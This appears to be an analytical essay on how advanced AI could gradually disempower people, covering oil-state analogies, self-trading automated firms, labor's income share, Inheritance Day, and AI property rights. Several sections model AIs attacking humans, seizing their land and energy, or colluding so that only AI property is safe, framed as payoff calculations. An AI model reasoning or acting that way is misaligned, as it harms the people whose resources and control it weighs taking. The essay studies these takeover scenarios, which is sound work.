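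A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need its citizens even less. Culture has a similar safeguard, since an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AIs could spread such an ideology among themselves, it could survive without human followers.

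In this account, no AI has to seek power or disobey its owner. A company whose managers approve every decision loses business to a faster one that lets AI decide. Students stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, so employers need the machines sooner. Trying to repair one institution can also put more strain on another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they now rely for that income on a government that doesn't need them.

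Peterson and colleagues described the same mechanism in 2017, writing that civilization serves people as long as they have skills or capital to offer. The argument's defenders and critics thus largely agree about why civilization has served people, but disagree about whether anything can take the place of human work.

Oil states suggest that the outcome is not fixed. Norway was a democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. Qatar's citizens are rich but have little say in government. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family grew rich while most people stayed poor. The institutions that existed before the money arrived seem to matter a lot. But all three governments still needed people to run their offices and armies, so none tests the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

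*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. The criticism is fair, because mass unemployment would probably begin while people could still vote, strike and block the construction of data centers, and they might stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that each country would fear falling behind the others. Those pressures already exist, but no one knows whether they would outweigh the anger of a majority who had lost their jobs.

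### Firms that trade only with each other

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with machines, each time because this raises profits. Then an investment fund run by software buys the company, and the battery company's customers become trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If every company changed in this way, the economy could keep growing without serving anyone.

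In the simplest version, one company uses steel to make mining robots and another uses mining robots to make steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so the two can expand forever even if nobody else wants steel or robots. Every trade between them is voluntary and benefits both by their own standards.

Alexander did not think such a loop was likely to form on purpose. The first companies exist to sell to people, later ones exist to sell to those companies, and people should remain the final shareholders. He was more worried about small errors accumulating along the chain. If there are 100 layers of companies between a consumer and a mine, and each layer preserves 99 percent of the previous layer's purpose, only about 37 percent of the consumer's original purpose would reach the mine.

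His point about shareholders is a good answer to the idea that an economy would gradually stop serving people merely because machines ran it. Owners can demand dividends and spend them on what they like. But this works only for people who own shares, and only while companies have to pay dividends.

### Labor's share of income

If machines were replacing people throughout the economy, workers should be receiving a smaller share of income. Kulveit and colleagues note that labor has received about 60 percent of US output for over a century. A narrower measure, which counts only employees' pay and benefits, has fallen to roughly half of US gross domestic income, which is low by postwar standards.

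The 60 percent also includes part of what self-employed people earn, so the two figures don't show a drop of ten points. The narrower measure was about 58 percent in 1970 and has fallen unevenly since, mostly before AI could do much office work. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, dominant companies and cheaper machinery. AI may have added to the more recent decline, but a single national figure can't show how much.

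Workers' pay can also rise while labor's share of income falls. If that share fell from 50 to 30 percent while the economy tripled, workers' total income would rise by 80 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people grow richer but have less influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities such as food and housing.

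### Living on property

People who can't live on wages might live on rent, interest and profits. If the woman in the example owns twice the land and energy she needs, she can live on half and rent the other half to an AI for 100 A an hour, which is twice the most she could earn by working. Peterson and colleagues add that an economy productive enough to make human skills worthless would also grow extremely fast and pay extraordinary returns on capital.

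The poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2 percent of its wealth. Even people who own capital could see their share shrink if AIs were allowed to own it too. *Dos Capital*, a skeptical commentary on this kind of future, argues that AIs would earn the best returns and end up controlling nearly everything.

They might do so even without better returns. Suppose humans own 99 percent of all capital, AIs own 1 percent, and both earn 20 percent a year. Humans spend half of their earnings and AIs reinvest everything. After 53 years, AIs own half of all capital. Human wealth has grown about 156-fold, so people can buy far more of anything machines can make. But total wealth has grown about 312-fold, and if the price of land has risen with it, human wealth buys only half as much land as before. Whether people flourish then depends on how much of what they need is scarce.

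Peterson and colleagues revive "Inheritance Day", a proposal from Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, as a way to provide for people without capital. On a chosen day, everyone alive would receive an equal share of all the unclaimed resources in space. The distribution would happen only once, and people would provide for their children out of their own shares. Present owners would lose nothing, so they would have less reason to object than they do to taxes. Since hardly anyone knows how to manage such an asset, a trust would hold most of each share and release it slowly.

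The trust is a sensible precaution. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold their vouchers for very little, and a few insiders ended up with the most valuable firms.

*Foresight Institute's Iterate the Game*, the last chapter of *Gaming the Future*, is less specific. It lists a system of property rights among the book's proposals but leaves the division of space to future negotiations. It also predicts that competition will push most activity toward subsistence, because whatever uses resources most efficiently grows fastest. People who preferred comfort to growth could still live well in "pockets" of surplus. These pockets could be larger than today's world, but they would last only if competitors respected the owners' rights.

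Shares in space would also have to be settled early. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company that seized the solar system's unclaimed resources, perhaps gaining a billion times as much energy as the Earth gets from the Sun, could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. Claims to other stars would be even harder to protect. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, from August 2026, discusses putting a superintelligent guard on every probe to stop colonists from taking what belongs to others. The guard would have to prevent theft, because a court on Earth might not hear of it for centuries. A human owner would therefore depend entirely on how well the guard was designed.

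### Keeping up with the machines

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson suggest a third source of bargaining power besides work and property. People might use AI, biotechnology and devices connected to the brain to become more capable. If this made the woman in the example ten times as productive, her hour would be worth up to 500 A, five times her upkeep.

The advantage might not last. If the value of her land for AI use doubled every year, it would exceed her new wage in less than two and a half years. To keep her advantage, she would have to improve as fast as the machines, but a brain can't be copied or redesigned as freely as software. In chess teams that combined humans and computers, the humans at first improved the computer's play but later mostly added mistakes. Augmentation could give people more time and might help them judge what AI systems are doing, but it is a weak basis for permanent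 economic independence.

### Rights for AIs

Some writers hope to protect human property by giving AIs property too. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and AIs with different goals will otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma. Humans can switch AIs off, AIs may become able to disempower humans, and each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. In this example, the first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AIs'.

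| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict. Economic rights would let humans and AIs make many small trades over a long period, which a war would end. If this trade is worth 4 to each side, mutual peace gives each a payoff of 7, and neither can gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Barnett has also argued that AIs with legal ways to pursue their goals would have less reason to rebel.

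However, the new game has two stable outcomes, peace and mutual attack. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Rights make peace possible, but each side also has to trust that the other prefers peace.

The gains from trade must also be large enough to give an AI a reason for peace. In the example with products A and B, an AI gains less than 50 A from an hour of human work, but could gain 100 A by taking the resources that support the worker. Trade in labor alone would then give it little reason for peace. Trade in property gives it more. If the AI can rent the resources for 80 A, seizing them saves it only the rent, and it might lose more than 80 A in a fight.

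This proposal conflicts with the hope that people can live on income from their property. AIs that own capital have more to lose from war, but they can also accumulate capital faster than people do. The law could limit what AIs own, but they would then have less reason to uphold it.

### Why superhuman agents might respect human property

*On Owning Galaxies*, a LessWrong essay, ridicules the expectation that OpenAI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies, and argues that there is no good reason to assume property rights would survive superintelligence. A commenter agrees that they might not, but replies that AI could remain aligned as it is today, by following its developer's specification in the spirit intended. Such an AI need not have any view about who deserves a galaxy. If its specification required it to obey the law, it would leave owners alone even if they were useless to it.

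This is probably the most direct way for human property to survive, but it gives up much of the appeal of the argument from voluntary exchange. The hope in *Gaming the Future* was that people would not have to worry about the goals of AIs as long as all dealings were voluntary. Here their property is safe because developers succeeded in giving the AIs a particular goal.

Agents with no such goal might still have selfish reasons to respect property. *Iterate the Game* proposes arrangements that future players expect to gain more by keeping than by trying to overthrow. Suppose an AI owns 1,000 units of wealth under a system of law and could take 10 more from humans. If there is a 2 percent chance that the other AIs will then treat it as an outlaw and take everything it owns, it gains 10 but loses 20 on average, so it does better to leave the humans alone.

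But the other AIs might not see a theft from humans as a threat to themselves. If they shared an understanding that only AI property was safe, the risk might fall to 0.1 percent, and the theft would be worth that risk. People have often respected property only within their own group. The state of Georgia, for example, protected its white citizens' land while taking the Cherokees'. And if AIs could merge or verify each other's code, as some writers expect, they might not need a general respect for property to keep peace among themselves.

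Human history also offers more encouraging examples. The Grosvenor family acquired what became some of the most expensive land in London through a marriage in 1677, and still owns much of it. Tenants far outnumber the family and don't need its labor, yet they pay rent. The French and Russian aristocracies, however, lost land in revolutions. British courts and politicians had their own reasons to protect property. Some of those reasons came from sharing a society with the owners, and superhuman agents might have no such ties to humans.

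AIs might also leave people alone because they would give up almost nothing by doing so. Peterson and colleagues quote Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. He calculated that one galaxy out of 100 billion would give every person alive about 50 star systems. Even a slight preference for keeping its promises could be enough for an AI to honor a claim that small.

This argument is strongest late in the process, when humans own a tiny fraction of everything. At the start humans own nearly everything, so AIs give up the most by respecting human property. But humans have some protection at that stage, because AIs still need them to run power stations and chip factories. The most dangerous period may come in between, when AIs no longer need human help but humans still hold most of the land, energy and legal claims.

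Human owners would need some means of enforcement during that period. *Foresight Institute's Defend Against Physical Threats* proposes "active shields", like the network of armed monitors in a 2017 paper by the same authors. People would have to agree on the rules and install the shields while they still had the power to do so. The book admits to a "great fear" that the shield would itself amount to a permanent military takeover.
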